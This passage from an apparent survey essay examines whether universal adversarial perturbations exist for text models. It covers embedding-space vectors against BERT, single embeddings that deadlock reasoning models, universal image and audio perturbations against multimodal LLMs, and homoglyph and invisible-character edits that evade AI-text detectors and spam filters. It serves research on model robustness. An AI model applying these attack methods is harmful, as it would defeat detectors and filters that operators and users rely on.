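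The weakest objection is that a vector has a fixed number of entries, so no single vector fits both a 12-token sentence and a 300-token review. Speech recordings also vary in length, yet Zhang and colleagues' survey lists several universal perturbations for audio classifiers.

The cap on size is much harder to carry over to text, where the smallest edit inserts, removes or replaces one token. An attack can limit the number of edited tokens, and Zhang, Bai and Huang set that limit at one, but counting edits doesn't measure how big each edit is. The same number of edits also changes a larger share of a shorter text, since one token is 10% of a ten-token caption and 0.5% of a 200-token review.

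Without small changes, the attacker has far fewer options. With a maximum change of 10, each of a photograph's roughly 150,000 pixel values can change by any of 21 whole numbers (from −10 to 10), so there are $21^{150{,}000}$ permitted patterns, a number with nearly 200,000 digits. A trigger of three tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 has $30{,}000^3$ possibilities, or 27 trillion, which has 14 digits. Each of the three tokens must have a large effect, whereas an image attacker can combine a huge number of changes that each have almost none.

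Text perturbations are also easier to notice than a faint pattern in a photograph. Any reader would see that "zoning tapping fiennes" doesn't belong at the start of a film review. Zhang and colleagues note that people can easily detect the 2019 text attacks because the words carry no meaning. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification*, Gao and Oates (2019) similarly think the word sequences that Behjati and colleagues found are unlikely to preserve the grammar or meaning of the original text. They set out to find something closer to the image result.

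### One small vector, added to every token

Gao and Oates applied the image recipe to the numbers inside a text model instead of to the text. Their model was BERT, which they trained end to end on each task. They looked for a vector $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} l(w, x_i+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the sample texts, $w$ is BERT's fixed parameters, and $l$ is the loss. As $\xi$ did for images, $\epsilon$ caps the perturbation's norm, here with $p=2$.

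The new part is the meaning of $x_i+\delta$. If a text has $m$ tokens with embeddings $e_{i,1},\dots,e_{i,m}$, the perturbed version is

$$e_{i,1}+\delta,\;\; e_{i,2}+\delta,\;\; \dots,\;\; e_{i,m}+\delta$$

Every token gets the same $\delta$. Gao and Oates call this universality "token-agnostic". It deals with the problem of length, because a longer text receives more copies of the vector.

The search is simpler than the one for images. It starts with $\delta=0$, computes the gradient of the loss on a batch of 32 texts, moves $\delta$ a step, and shrinks it to length $\epsilon$ if it is longer than that. The researchers found each vector on a task's training data and tested it on held-out inputs. The table shows three of their four tasks: SST-2 (whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative), QNLI (whether a sentence contains the answer to a question) and CoLA (whether a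 sentence is acceptable English). The SST-2 and QNLI scores are percentages of correct answers. The CoLA score is a correlation multiplied by 100, so 0 means no better than guessing.

| Task | No perturbation | Random vector, length 0.2 | Optimised, 0.05 | Optimised, 0.1 | Optimised, 0.15 | Optimised, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.9 | 93.1 | 89.2 | 82.3 | 70.4 | 58.5 |
| QNLI | 91.8 | 91.5 | 91.6 | 89.7 | 84.4 | 49.9 |
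| CoLA | 58.5 | 57.8 | 58.0 | 56.6 | 27.8 | 16.8 |

On the fourth task, recognising paraphrases, the score fell from 88.2% to 74.8%. A random vector of the same length had almost no effect on any task, so the direction of $\delta$ matters, as it does for images.

SST-2 and QNLI each have two labels in roughly equal numbers, so a model that gave every input the same label would be about 50% accurate, which matches the QNLI result. The drops in accuracy imply fooling rates of at least 34% on SST-2 and 42% on QNLI.

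The researchers also optimised a separate vector for each token in the vocabulary, with the same cap, but these lowered accuracy less than the single shared vector did. On QNLI they left accuracy at 90.8%. Separate vectors could do at least as well as the shared one, since they could all be set equal to it. They probably did worse because most tokens are rare, so the search seldom updates their vectors, while every token in every text helps to improve a shared vector. The shared vector also needs little data. With the cap at 0.15, a vector from a tenth of the SST-2 training data left accuracy at 66.3%, compared with 66.2% for one from nine tenths.

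It is harder to judge whether $\delta$ is small, because people don't look at embeddings. Gao and Oates capped its length well below the average length of a token's embedding, but they don't report that average, so there is no counterpart to the 4% figure for images. As a substitute for visibility, they compared each token's five nearest neighbours in the vocabulary before and after the shift. With $\delta$ at length 0.2, between 83% and 88% of the neighbours stayed the same, depending on the task, compared with 88% to 89% for a random vector.

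BERT does have a universal perturbation in embedding space, a fixed, fairly small vector that works on unseen inputs and does far more damage than random noise. This rules out the idea that text models lack the weakness that image models have. But the vector is hard to apply, because a user supplies tokens and BERT looks up their embeddings in a table. The user can choose which rows the model reads but can't change their contents.

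Adding $\delta$ to every token's embedding amounts to changing the model, whereas an image attack changes only the input. Before any other computation, BERT adds a vector to each token's embedding to mark its position in the text. These position vectors are among BERT's parameters, and adding $\delta$ to all of them has exactly the same effect as adding it to every token's embedding.

### Why rounding removes the effect

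Turning perturbed embeddings into text requires projecting them. To see what this does to a small vector, suppose the vocabulary has four words with two-dimensional embeddings: "a" at (0, 0), "film" at (4, 0), "movie" at (4, 3) and "dull" at (0, 4). The input is "a dull film", and the universal vector is $\delta = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1.

| Word | Embedding | After adding $\delta$ | Distance to original word | Distance to nearest other word | Rounds to |
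|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 3.26 (dull) | a |
| dull | (0, 4) | (0.6, 4.8) | 1 | 3.85 (movie) | dull |
| film | (4, 0) | (4.6, 0.8) | 1 | 2.28 (movie) | film |

Now suppose the model gives a word at $(x, y)$ a score of $0.6x + 0.8y$, adds up the scores, and classifies the review as positive if the total is above 8.5. The original words score 0, 3.2 and 2.4, for a total of 5.6, so the review is negative. Adding $\delta$ raises each word's score by 1, which brings the total to 8.6 and changes the classification to positive. Rounding then removes the perturbation completely, giving back "a dull film" and a total of 5.6.

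A longer vector doesn't necessarily help. At length 2, in the same direction, the perturbed total is 11.6, which is clearly positive. "Film" now rounds to "movie", but the other two words still round to themselves. The resulting text, "a dull movie", has a total of 8.0, which still counts as negative. Most of the vector's effect came from small pushes on all the words, and rounding keeps only the pushes that reach another word.

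If a token's nearest neighbour is at distance $D$, any shift shorter than $D/2$ rounds back to the original token. This holds for Euclidean distance, and a similar rule holds for angles under cosine similarity. Gao and Oates offer their neighbour figures as evidence that the change is slight. But a token that keeps nearly all its neighbours has probably not moved far enough to become a different token, which is a problem for anyone who wants an attack in text.

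Direct evidence of rounding back comes from another setting. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) uses perturbed embeddings to help a model learn tasks in succession. As a check, the researchers mapped each perturbed embedding to the vocabulary token with the highest cosine similarity. They conclude that the perturbations can substantially change the model's continuous representations without changing the recovered tokens.

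Gao and Oates did try to produce text from their vector. They shifted every token in the vocabulary by the vector and found its closest neighbour. Then, in each input, they swapped only the token whose replacement was furthest from it. They print five examples from CoLA but don't report how often the swaps fool BERT.

The examples raise further doubts. In one, "the bears sniffed" becomes "a bears sniffed", and in another "a book" becomes "the book". A single fixed vector can't make "the" round to "a" and also make "a" round to "the", because a shift that moves "the" past the halfway point towards "a" moves "a" further from "the". The procedure must therefore have skipped the original word and taken the closest other one. If so, the swaps mostly reflect which words were already neighbours, and the optimised vector contributed little. CoLA also tests whether a sentence is acceptable English,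 so BERT's changed answer for "a bears sniffed" was correct.

### An embedding with no word near it

An attacker could avoid rounding back by inserting an extra embedding instead of slightly shifting the existing ones, optimising it freely, and then looking for a real token close to the result. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, tested this on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They aimed to stop the model from ever reaching an answer, rather than to make it give a wrong one, but they faced the same problem of getting from an embedding to a real token.

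They optimised one embedding on 20 mathematics problems and prepended it to new ones. With the embedding, R1-Llama, a model with 8 billion parameters, reached the 4,000-token limit on each of 50 test problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Without it, the model reached the limit on 2% of problems and used 921 tokens on average.

Replacing the embedding with the nearest vocabulary token wiped out the effect. The loss that the researchers had been minimising returned to roughly its level before training. To see why, they optimised two such embeddings, $e_1$ and $e_2$, from different random starts and tested the points on the line between them:

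$$e(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,e_1 + \alpha\,e_2, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The loss stayed low near both ends, so each embedding could move a little and still work. After projection, the loss was high along the whole line, even at the ends. The team concludes that the nearest real token is usually further away than the embedding can move without losing its effect.

This failure differs from the one in the "dull film" example, where the perturbed points were so close to real words that rounding restored the original text. Here, there is no original word to restore, and the word closest to the optimised point is too far away to have the same effect.

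The researchers made several attempts to close the gap:

- They added random noise to the embedding during training, so that it would learn to tolerate displacement. Training still succeeded with noise of standard deviation 0.2, about ten times the spread of the values in the model's own embedding table. Projection still destroyed the effect.
- They projected during training, replacing the embedding with its nearest token every 300 steps and then continuing. The loss jumped at each replacement, and the jumps did not shrink over time.
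- They tried other measures of distance, reduced the number of dimensions before projecting, and used ten embeddings instead of one. Ten embeddings recovered faster after each projection, but the jumps remained large.

The noise result is the most informative because it suggests that distance alone isn't the problem. Random noise in thousands of dimensions mostly points in directions that make no difference to the model. Projection specifically removes whatever the optimised embedding has that no vocabulary token has, and that could easily be what makes the embedding effective.

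All of this is evidence against optimising in continuous space and rounding afterwards. It doesn't rule out a sequence of real tokens with the same effect, and methods that test tokens directly don't need to round. Even rounding doesn't always fail completely, since Behjati and colleagues found their triggers for LSTMs by projecting after every step.

### Language models that take images or sound

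If the sceptics are right that discrete input is the obstacle, a language model should become vulnerable to small universal perturbations once it accepts continuous input. Many current models already do, in the form of images. Typically, a vision encoder turns a picture into vectors, which the language model processes alongside the embeddings of the user's words. These vectors don't have to match anything in the vocabulary, so an attacker who changes pixels can give the language model vectors that lie between word embeddings, which typed text can't produce.

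Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) ran essentially this test in *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models*. For each vision encoder, they used 200,000 ImageNet photographs to compute one perturbation that changed no pixel by more than 16 (the 2017 limit was 10). They then added it to the pictures in standard question-answering tests. The table gives the scores before and after.

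| Model | VQAv2 (general questions) | ScienceQA (multiple choice) | TextVQA (text in pictures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 80.0 → 0.3 | 73.4 → 0.7 | 61.3 → 0.6 |
| LLaVA | 56.6 → 2.1 | 59.5 → 1.7 | 50.2 → 2.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 75.6 → 46.8 | 54.3 → 44.6 | 32.5 → 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 78.8 → 42.8 | 76.0 → 66.3 | 59.9 → 43.8 |

On VQAv2, the fooling rate must be at least 79% for LLaVA-1.5 and 36% for Qwen2.5-VL, a model from 2025. The two LLaVA models share a vision encoder, and the same perturbation disrupted both. Their scores on multiple-choice questions are far below what guessing would give, because they often produced repetitive or meaningless phrases instead of answers. The effect on the other two models is smaller, especially on ScienceQA, where the wording of a question may often be enough to answer it.

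Three other methods for making universal perturbations, under the same cap on strength, reduced LLaVA-1.5's VQAv2 score only to between 69.6 and 74.7, so the pattern's strength alone doesn't explain the collapse.

Kim and colleagues optimised their perturbations against the vision encoder and never used the language model, so the weakness could lie entirely in the encoder. Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues (2026), in *LAMP*, optimised through the language model's layers. They studied questions about several images and added two fixed perturbations to two of the images, with a maximum pixel change of 12. The average success rate was 75.8% across seven models, only one of which they had used to make the perturbations. They count any incorrect output as a success and don't mention excluding questions that a model gets wrong without the perturbations, so the share of answers that changed is probably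 lower. The comparison with earlier universal attacks is more reliable because it uses the same measure, on which the strongest earlier attack reached 56.3%.

Closed commercial models are vulnerable too. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) made one perturbation for each target image, designed to make a model respond to any other image as if it showed the target. On images not used in the search, their success rate was higher than that of the strongest earlier universal method by 23.7 percentage points on GPT-4o and 19.9 on Gemini 2.0.

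Discreteness alone does not protect a model; text is protected because an attacker has to supply the tokens themselves. Some systems turn images into discrete tokens before processing them, and *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) measured how many of these tokens change when an attacker slightly alters the pixels. In two versions of a model called FuseLIP, about 125 of the 128 tokens changed on average, even when the attack failed to change the final answer. The perturbations were not shown to be universal. A word's embedding starts exactly on a vocabulary point, so a small shift rounds back to the same word. An image's features can start close to the border between two tokens, and the encoder can amplify a small change in the pixels before any rounding happens.

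For sound, the evidence partly supports the other side. In *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) optimised a short audio clip to play before any recording of speech, aiming to make a model that transcribes speech produce no output. A 0.64-second clip never silenced Qwen2-Audio on the test recordings, but a 1.6-second clip silenced it on 95.5% of them and a 3.2-second clip on 100%. Granite-Speech was harder to attack. The 3.2-second clip silenced it on 98.5% of recordings when it generated text in the simplest way, but on only 46.0% when it compared several possible outputs as it went.

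This confirms that a universal attack can work through a continuous input of variable length. But Ma and colleagues put their clip before the speech instead of mixing it in, just as a text attack puts a trigger before the input text.

### The case for counting inserted phrases anyway

Defenders of triggers can point to the audio result and argue that the definition uses addition only for convenience. Adding numbers is the natural way to combine a pattern with a photograph, but the natural way to combine two stretches of speech or text is to place one before the other. Either way, the change is fixed and reusable. Ma and colleagues call their clip universal, and in their survey, Zhang and colleagues count an attack that appends the same dummy frames to any video as a variant of the universal attack.

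A sceptic can reply that image research has a separate name, adversarial patch, for a change that is obvious but confined to a small area, like a sticker on the picture. A trigger resembles a patch much more than it resembles the faint pattern of 2017. A defender can look for a foreign phrase and delete it, as one can cover up a sticker, but can't cut out a pattern spread over every pixel. For this reason, Ishmam and colleagues did not test one well-known defence that works by masking visible patches. The comparison is imperfect, because a sticker hides part of the picture while a trigger leaves every original word in place.

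The objection that changes to text are visible is much weaker when no person reads the input. A search system, for example, may score millions of passages and show a person ten. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) covers models that score text, such as those that find and rank passages for a search engine or judge the output of other models. It cites earlier work in which text inserted into passages caused all of these kinds of models to score the passages' relevance incorrectly. Those insertions need not be universal, but they show that a conspicuous phrase can change a model's score before anyone sees the phrase.

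But the cap on the size of an image perturbation both hides the change and keeps the correct label the same. An inserted phrase carries no assurance that the label will stay the same, whether or not the phrase needs to go unnoticed. A single added word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and a model that then changes its answer has not made a mistake.

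## The view that the universal thing in text is an editing rule

A third group looks for a universal editing procedure instead of a fixed string. Maimon and Rokach (2022), in *A universal adversarial policy for text classifiers*, argue that the same pattern can be added to any photograph, but the same phrase added to every text looks noticeably unnatural. An editing rule applies one procedure to every text, but the edits it produces depend on the text, so each can fit the sentence around it. The rule can also be limited to edits that preserve meaning, such as replacing a word with a synonym, whereas an added phrase can change the correct answer.

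A universal perturbation for images is also an editing rule. "Add $v$ to any picture" is a fixed instruction that gives a different result for each picture, and "replace 'movie' with 'film'" is just as fixed. But a rule for text can depend on the text in far more complicated ways, and some of those make the word "universal" meaningless.

### Which rules can count

Write $R$ for the rule and $f$ for the classifier. The natural version of the 2017 condition is then

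$$\Pr_{x}\big(f(R(x)) \neq f(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

This view doesn't limit what $R$ may do, so $R$ could be "search for an adversarial version of $x$ and return it". TextFooler, the attack in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), does this. It works on one text at a time, replacing words and querying the model as it goes, and it succeeded on 99.7% of film reviews, 97.8% of Yelp reviews and 95.8% of SNLI sentence pairs. If TextFooler is universal because it runs the same program on every text, then every other reliable attack on single inputs is universal too, and the term no longer distinguishes the 2017 result from earlier work.

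One remedy is to require that the rule be applied without querying the model. Querying the model to create the rule is still allowed, as in the image algorithm. This requirement excludes TextFooler, whose number of queries grows almost in proportion to the length of the text, at two to eight per word. A 200-word review therefore takes at least 400 queries.

The rule also has to be short. Otherwise it could contain a complete copy of the classifier and run the search on the copy, without breaking the ban on queries. A length limit alone wouldn't be enough, because TextFooler's instructions are short and it gets everything specific to the text from its queries.

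"Short" here has to mean much smaller than the model. The 2017 image pattern takes roughly 80 kilobytes to store, while VGG-16, one of the networks it fools, has about 138 million parameters and takes more than 500 megabytes. A three-token trigger fits in six bytes, so a rule for text could be thousands of times larger than a trigger and still be no larger than the image pattern.

### Find-and-replace rules

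In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) were looking for bugs more than attacks. Their rules are find-and-replace instructions that keep a sentence's meaning but turn some of the model's correct answers into wrong ones. The search needs only the model's answers, not its gradients.

1. Take a sentence that the model gets right. Generate paraphrases by machine-translating it into other languages and back, and run the model on them until its answer changes.
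2. Turn each successful paraphrase into candidate rules. If changing "What color is it?" to "Which color is it?" changes the answer, the simplest candidate is "What" → "Which". Others include the neighbouring word, or just its part of speech, which gives "What NOUN" → "Which NOUN".
3. Apply each candidate to many sentences and discard it if it keeps the meaning less than 90% of the time. "What" → "Which" fails because it also produces "Which is he doing?"
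4. From the remaining rules, choose a small set that together changes as many answers as possible.

To judge whether a paraphrase $x'$ means the same as the original $x$, the researchers use a score based on translation:

$$S(x,x') = \min\left(1,\; \frac{P(x'\mid x)}{P(x\mid x)}\right)$$

$P(x'\mid x)$ is the probability of getting $x'$ by translating $x$ into another language and back. The division is needed because a sentence with many good paraphrases gives each one a low probability. Two sentences count as equivalent if they score above a cut-off based on crowd workers' judgements.

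Step 4 looks for the set of rules $\mathcal{R}$, limited in number, that maximises

$$\sum_{x} \max_{r\in \mathcal{R}}\; S(x,r(x))\,\text{SEA}(x,r(x))$$

where SEA is 1 if rule $r$ keeps the meaning of $x$ and changes the answer, and 0 otherwise. Each sentence counts only once, for the best rule that works on it. Suppose one rule flips questions 1 to 5, a second flips 2 to 4, and a third flips only question 8, all with the same meaning scores. The best pair is the first and the third, even though the second flips more questions than the third. Finding the best set exactly is impractical, so the algorithm keeps adding whichever rule gains most, which guarantees at least 63% of the best possible total.

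The team tried this on three models: BiDAF for reading comprehension, a model that answers multiple-choice questions about pictures, and the simple classifier fastText for sentiment. The table gives the share of previously correct answers that became wrong.

| Task | Rule | Correct answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | "?" → "??" | 3% |
| Reading comprehension | "What did", "What was" → "And what did", "And what was" | 2% |
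| Questions about pictures | "What NOUN" → "Which NOUN" | 3.9% |
| Questions about pictures | "color" → "colour" | 2.2% |
| Sentiment | "is" → "was" | 4% |
| Sentiment | "movie" → "film" | 2% |

These rules are short and need no queries when someone applies them, so they pass both tests above. They fall far short of "most inputs", though, partly because a rule doesn't always apply. The last one, for example, doesn't change a review without the word "movie". But even doubling the question mark, which is possible for nearly every question, flips only 3% of BiDAF's correct answers. That rule is in effect a one-character trigger that wouldn't change a person's answer, so it is about as close as a text edit can get to a faint pattern on a photograph.

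Sets of rules do better than single rules. The researchers asked 26 people with graduate training in the field to review 20 rules for each of two tasks and keep up to ten that preserved meaning. The accepted rules flipped 14.2% of correct answers to questions about pictures and 10.9% of correct sentiment labels. Rules the same experts wrote themselves flipped about 3%. The picture model originally answered only 55.6% of questions correctly, so 14.2% of its correct answers is about 8% of all questions.

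Even this may overstate how well the rules work as a universal attack. The selection formula counts a sentence if any rule in the set works on it. If the 14.2% was counted the same way, an attacker would have to know which rule to apply to each question, and finding out would take queries. Ribeiro and colleagues also counted the flips on the same validation data they used to choose the rules, so they did not test the rules on held-out inputs.

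On average, the experts judged that 17.32 of the 20 sentiment rules preserved meaning, but only 8.69 of the 20 rules for picture questions, although every rule had passed the automatic 90% test. One rule they rejected replaces "on" with "in", which turns "What is on?" into "What is in?" The translation score is evidently too lenient, and a search that relied on it alone would accept as label-preserving many edits that people would reject.

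Searching each sentence separately for a paraphrase that changes the model's answer works far more often than applying any single rule. In a sample of 100 correctly answered inputs per task, the best automatic paraphrase changed the answer and kept the meaning in 36% of comparisons for questions about pictures and 26% for sentiment. Most of the models' weakness seems specific to individual sentences, with only a small part that a common rule can exploit.

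Retraining on examples made with the accepted rules reduced the errors those rules caused from 12.6% to 1.4% for questions about pictures and from 12.6% to 3.4% for sentiment analysis. Unlike the image researchers, Ribeiro and colleagues tested the retrained models only against the old rules, so a new search might have found other rules that still caused errors.

Each of these rules applies only to sentences that contain a particular word or pattern. *Universal Rules for Fooling Deep Neural Networks based Text Classification* (2019) aims more broadly to find "sample agnostic" rules that could turn any text into an adversarial example. But a rule can apply to nearly every input and still change few answers, as the doubled question mark did.

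### One search policy for every text

Maimon and Rokach apply the same policy for choosing edits to every text, rather than a fixed list of replacements. They train the policy with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. At each step, the policy selects one of the synonym replacements that TextFooler also uses, and over many attempts it learns which choices tend to lead to a wrong answer. The trained policy then guides the search on texts it was not trained on.

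The smallest training set had 500 texts, and Maimon and Rokach's code also has settings for 750, 950, 25,000 and 50,000. With 500 texts, the code runs 25,000 training episodes, or about 50 attempts per text, so the policy needs many attempts at each text even though it needs few texts. Maimon and Rokach attacked BERT and LSTM classifiers on film reviews, toxic comments and medical texts, and only BERT on inference between pairs of sentences.

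The researchers conclude that "universal adversarial patterns exist in the text domain as well". Their policy carries over to new texts, which is evidence of some regularity in which edits fool a classifier. But it carries over as a way of searching for edits. The researchers count "oracle access", meaning queries to the classifier, alongside the success rate, so the policy apparently still queries the classifier on each new text and therefore fails the first test.

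A high success rate wouldn't change this, because TextFooler already succeeds on nearly every text without learning anything from previous texts. A learned policy can reduce the number of queries needed. A policy that chose all its edits without feedback from the classifier, and still fooled it on most held-out texts, would be much stronger evidence for a universal rule, provided the policy was also much smaller than the classifier.

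*Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (2024) uses the word "universal" more loosely still, for a learned paraphrasing policy whose output is useful for training several classifiers. On a five-grade sentiment task, retraining with those paraphrases changed the classifiers' accuracy by less than two points in either direction. This result is about training data, so it gives little evidence on whether one rule fools many models.

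### Look-alike and invisible characters

The best candidates for a universal rule change how a computer stores the text but not how it looks. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes characters from different alphabets that look the same, and others that take up no space on the screen. A model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, works from the numbers, so replacing one letter with a lookalike can turn a common word into several rare pieces or into a token that stands for "unknown". A person would see no change and give the same answer.

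*Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) found that replacing characters with visually similar ones substantially reduced the performance of leading models but affected human readers mildly or not at all. *Fall of Giants* (2021) was, to its researchers' knowledge, the first study of invisible characters as an attack on machine learning.

*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) is the broadest early study. It tested up to five edits per text and also used control characters that reorder or delete what appears on the screen. The edits reduced the performance of a toxic-comment classifier by up to 75%. An attacker could also choose the wrong answer in advance. On an inference model with three labels, the attack produced the chosen label up to 80% of the time, compared with about 33% without edits. Invisible characters, however, had no effect on the models for toxic comments,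 sentiment or recognising names. The researchers think the tokenizers probably discard them.

Like TextFooler, the attack by Boucher and colleagues searches each text separately for the best places to edit, so these figures don't come from a universal rule. The search kept 32 candidate sets of edits and improved them over up to ten rounds, or a few hundred queries per text.

Edits made without consulting the model are a better test, and there are several such tests on detectors of AI-generated text. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) substituted look-alike characters at a set rate and tested the results on a detector built on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. Before the substitutions, the detector caught every AI-generated text in the sample. It missed 13% of them with 5% of characters changed and 41% with 20% changed. Changing 30% made no further difference.

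The effect depends heavily on the model. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) compares three detectors on RAID, a benchmark that includes texts with the edits already made. When look-alike characters replaced the originals, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT each missed 97.9% of the AI-generated texts, while the paper's own detector missed 0.6%. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT rely on how well a language model predicts the text, and odd characters make any text hard to predict. Luminol-AIDetect compares each text with a shuffled copy, and the edits presumably affect both similarly.

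So a short rule that never queries the model can produce wrong answers on nearly all texts of one class. The 97.9% is as high as the best image results, but it doesn't cover human-written texts, whose labels these edits presumably wouldn't change. Invisible characters failed against classifiers in 2021, and they can fail against recent ones too. A trained detector in *DetectRL-X* (2026) still scored about 93 to 98 out of 100 across its tests on texts with these characters inserted.

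Large language models have become harder to fool this way too. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that the most popular ones read many, but not all, look-alikes as the intended character. The researchers looked for exceptions by asking the models about individual characters. An attacker could do that once and reuse the list, and substituting characters from it would still count as a fixed rule. But whether a model can identify a character is only a rough guide to whether it will answer a whole question correctly.

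Cleaning the text before it reaches the model removes much of the problem. Boucher and colleagues turned each text into an image and read it back with character-recognition software. This stopped every attack with invisible, reordering or deleting characters and most of those with look-alikes, but it lowered the translation score on ordinary text by 6.2%. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) uses a method that needs less computation, a table that maps look-alikes to ordinary letters, because standard Unicode clean-up leaves many of them in place. Cleaning works on incoming text, but cleaning the training data as well does harm because it removes altered examples the model could have learned from.

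Many systems in use evidently don't clean text well enough. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested three phone apps, three online services and several downloadable models, and got altered spam past all of them. They checked that their invisible changes survived delivery over a real phone network. Training on altered messages protected their own models against similar alterations, but much less against look-alikes left out of the training.

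Encoding edits therefore come closest to a universal rule that leaves the correct answer unchanged, but they differ from the image result. The 2017 pattern is a small change both to the eye and in the numbers the network receives. Swapping in a look-alike letter is invisible to the reader but may give the model entirely different tokens. A complete table of look-alikes would restore the original text exactly, and with it the model's original answer. No such table exists for a photograph, because a slightly altered pixel value is as valid as the one it replaced.

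## Whether the added text changes the correct answer

A trigger fools a model only if the original answer is still correct after the trigger is added. If someone puts "this film is terrible" in front of a glowing review and a sentiment model switches from positive to negative, a careful reader might switch too, because the text now contains a negative judgement. This problem rarely arises with photographs, because a faint pattern is no evidence about whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, whereas words nearly always mean something. If the added phrase is real evidence for the new label, the model is responding to its meaning, and the phrase doesn't count as a universal adversarial perturbation.

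Behjati and colleagues' definition of an adversarial text requires that a human observer see the altered text as belonging to the same class as the original, but they did not ask any human observers. Like nearly everyone who works on triggers, they scored the model against the original labels and assumed that those still applied.

Write $f$ for the model, $g$ for a careful reader, and $t \oplus x$ for the text $x$ with the trigger $t$ added. A genuine error needs both

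$$f(t\oplus x)\neq f(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad g(t\oplus x)=g(x)$$

The fooling rate measures only the first condition, that the model's answer changes. If this holds for a share $F$ of inputs, and the correct answer stays the same for a share $P$, then both conditions hold for at least $F+P-1$ of inputs (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of $F$ and $P$. For example, a trigger that changes 80% of the model's answers and leaves 60% of the correct answers intact meets both conditions, and so fools the model, on between 40% and 60% of inputs.

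### Phrases that state the new label

To get triggers that read like English, Arockiaraj and colleagues allowed only common part-of-speech patterns, such as adverb-adjective-noun, and penalised word sequences to which GPT-2 assigned low probability. They did not bar sentiment words. The search returned phrases such as "irredeemably disgusting garbage", which cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to as little as 4%. Phrases like "wondrously radiant vitality" cut accuracy on negative reviews from 89% to 12%.

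These phrases are opinions about a film. In the paper's baselines, adding "bad bad bad", which the researchers wrote by hand, left 38% accuracy on positive reviews. An insult can therefore produce about 53 points of the 87-point fall without any search. The rest could be because "irredeemably disgusting garbage" is a harsher insult.

The team also looked at positive reviews that this phrase failed to flip. They suspect that some were too strongly positive for three words to outweigh, and that others described a film's faults before praising it, so the model gave more weight to the second half. If either explanation is right, the model treats the phrase as part of the review and weighs it against the rest, roughly as a person would.

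None of this proves that people would call the combined text negative. A review that opens with "irredeemably disgusting garbage" and then calls the film "as surreal as a dream" is confusing, and many readers would probably go with the longer part. Arockiaraj and colleagues report no test with readers, so we can't tell how much of the drop in accuracy is due to the model's mistakes.

This uncertainty also affects defences. The same team retrained a model on reviews with triggers attached, keeping the old labels, and accuracy on attacked negative reviews rose from 3% to 49%. If the added praise changed the correct answer, this would train the model to ignore opinions. But its accuracy on ordinary reviews rose slightly, from 82.5% to 83.9%, so the training did no visible harm.

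### Words added to a hypothesis

The inference results looked like the best evidence for triggers, but they are also where added text most easily changes the correct label. For example, the premise "A man plays a guitar on stage" entails the hypothesis "A man is playing an instrument". Putting "nobody" in front of the hypothesis gives "Nobody a man is playing an instrument". The nearest sensible reading of that ungrammatical sentence is a denial, so "contradiction" is arguably the correct answer.

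Added words can change the correct answer even when they don't negate anything. If they assert a claim, $B$, the model has to judge "$B$ and the original hypothesis".

| Original relation to the premise | Relation after adding $B$ |
|---|---|
| Entailment | Still entailment only if the premise also entails $B$ |
| Neutral | Neutral or contradiction |
| Contradiction | Always contradiction |

For entailment pairs, Song and colleagues found the triggers "he was jailed" and "a man stabbed his son", which cut accuracy to 0.06% and 0.03%. Hardly any premise in SNLI mentions a jailing or a stabbing, so "entailment" is no longer the right answer and dropping that label is not an error. This may be part of why entailment pairs are so easy to attack. Song and colleagues also tried 256 random three-word strings, and the best one cut accuracy to 0.36% without using gradients.

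But some words that sharply lower accuracy don't assert or deny anything. Wallace and colleagues put "championship" in front of entailment hypotheses, and the accuracy of their three models fell below 1%. Adding "tv" left one of the models with 1.45% accuracy. Arockiaraj and colleagues picked "spaghetti" by hand, and accuracy fell from 91% to 20%. A person would surely treat a stray "spaghetti" as a typing error. Wallace and colleagues trace the weakness to the training data, where certain words appear mostly in hypotheses with a particular label. "Nobody" is the word most strongly associated with contradiction. The models' errors on words like "spaghetti" are real mistakes, but "nobody" is a poor example because adding it can change the correct answer.

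Contradiction pairs are a cleaner test, because adding an assertion can't undo a contradiction. A single word had little effect on them in the 2019 experiments. Longer triggers have a much larger effect, as Song and colleagues found when they ran both their own method and the Wallace search on ESIM. The figures are percentage accuracy on contradiction pairs, which was 79.8% before any trigger was added.

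| Words added | Wallace search | Song and colleagues' natural phrases | Best of 256 random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47.2 | 54.6 | 61.5 |
| 5 | 13.4 | 40.1 | 53.4 |
| 8 | 23.0 | 26.8 | 50.8 |

The five-word trigger was "mammals tall beings interact near". Because it ends in "near", it could make the hypothesis part of a longer phrase that no longer asserts it, as in "interact near a man sleeping". This leaves some doubt about whether the correct answer stayed the same, but these figures are still better evidence that the model was fooled than the near-zero scores on entailment.

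### A penalty for changed meaning

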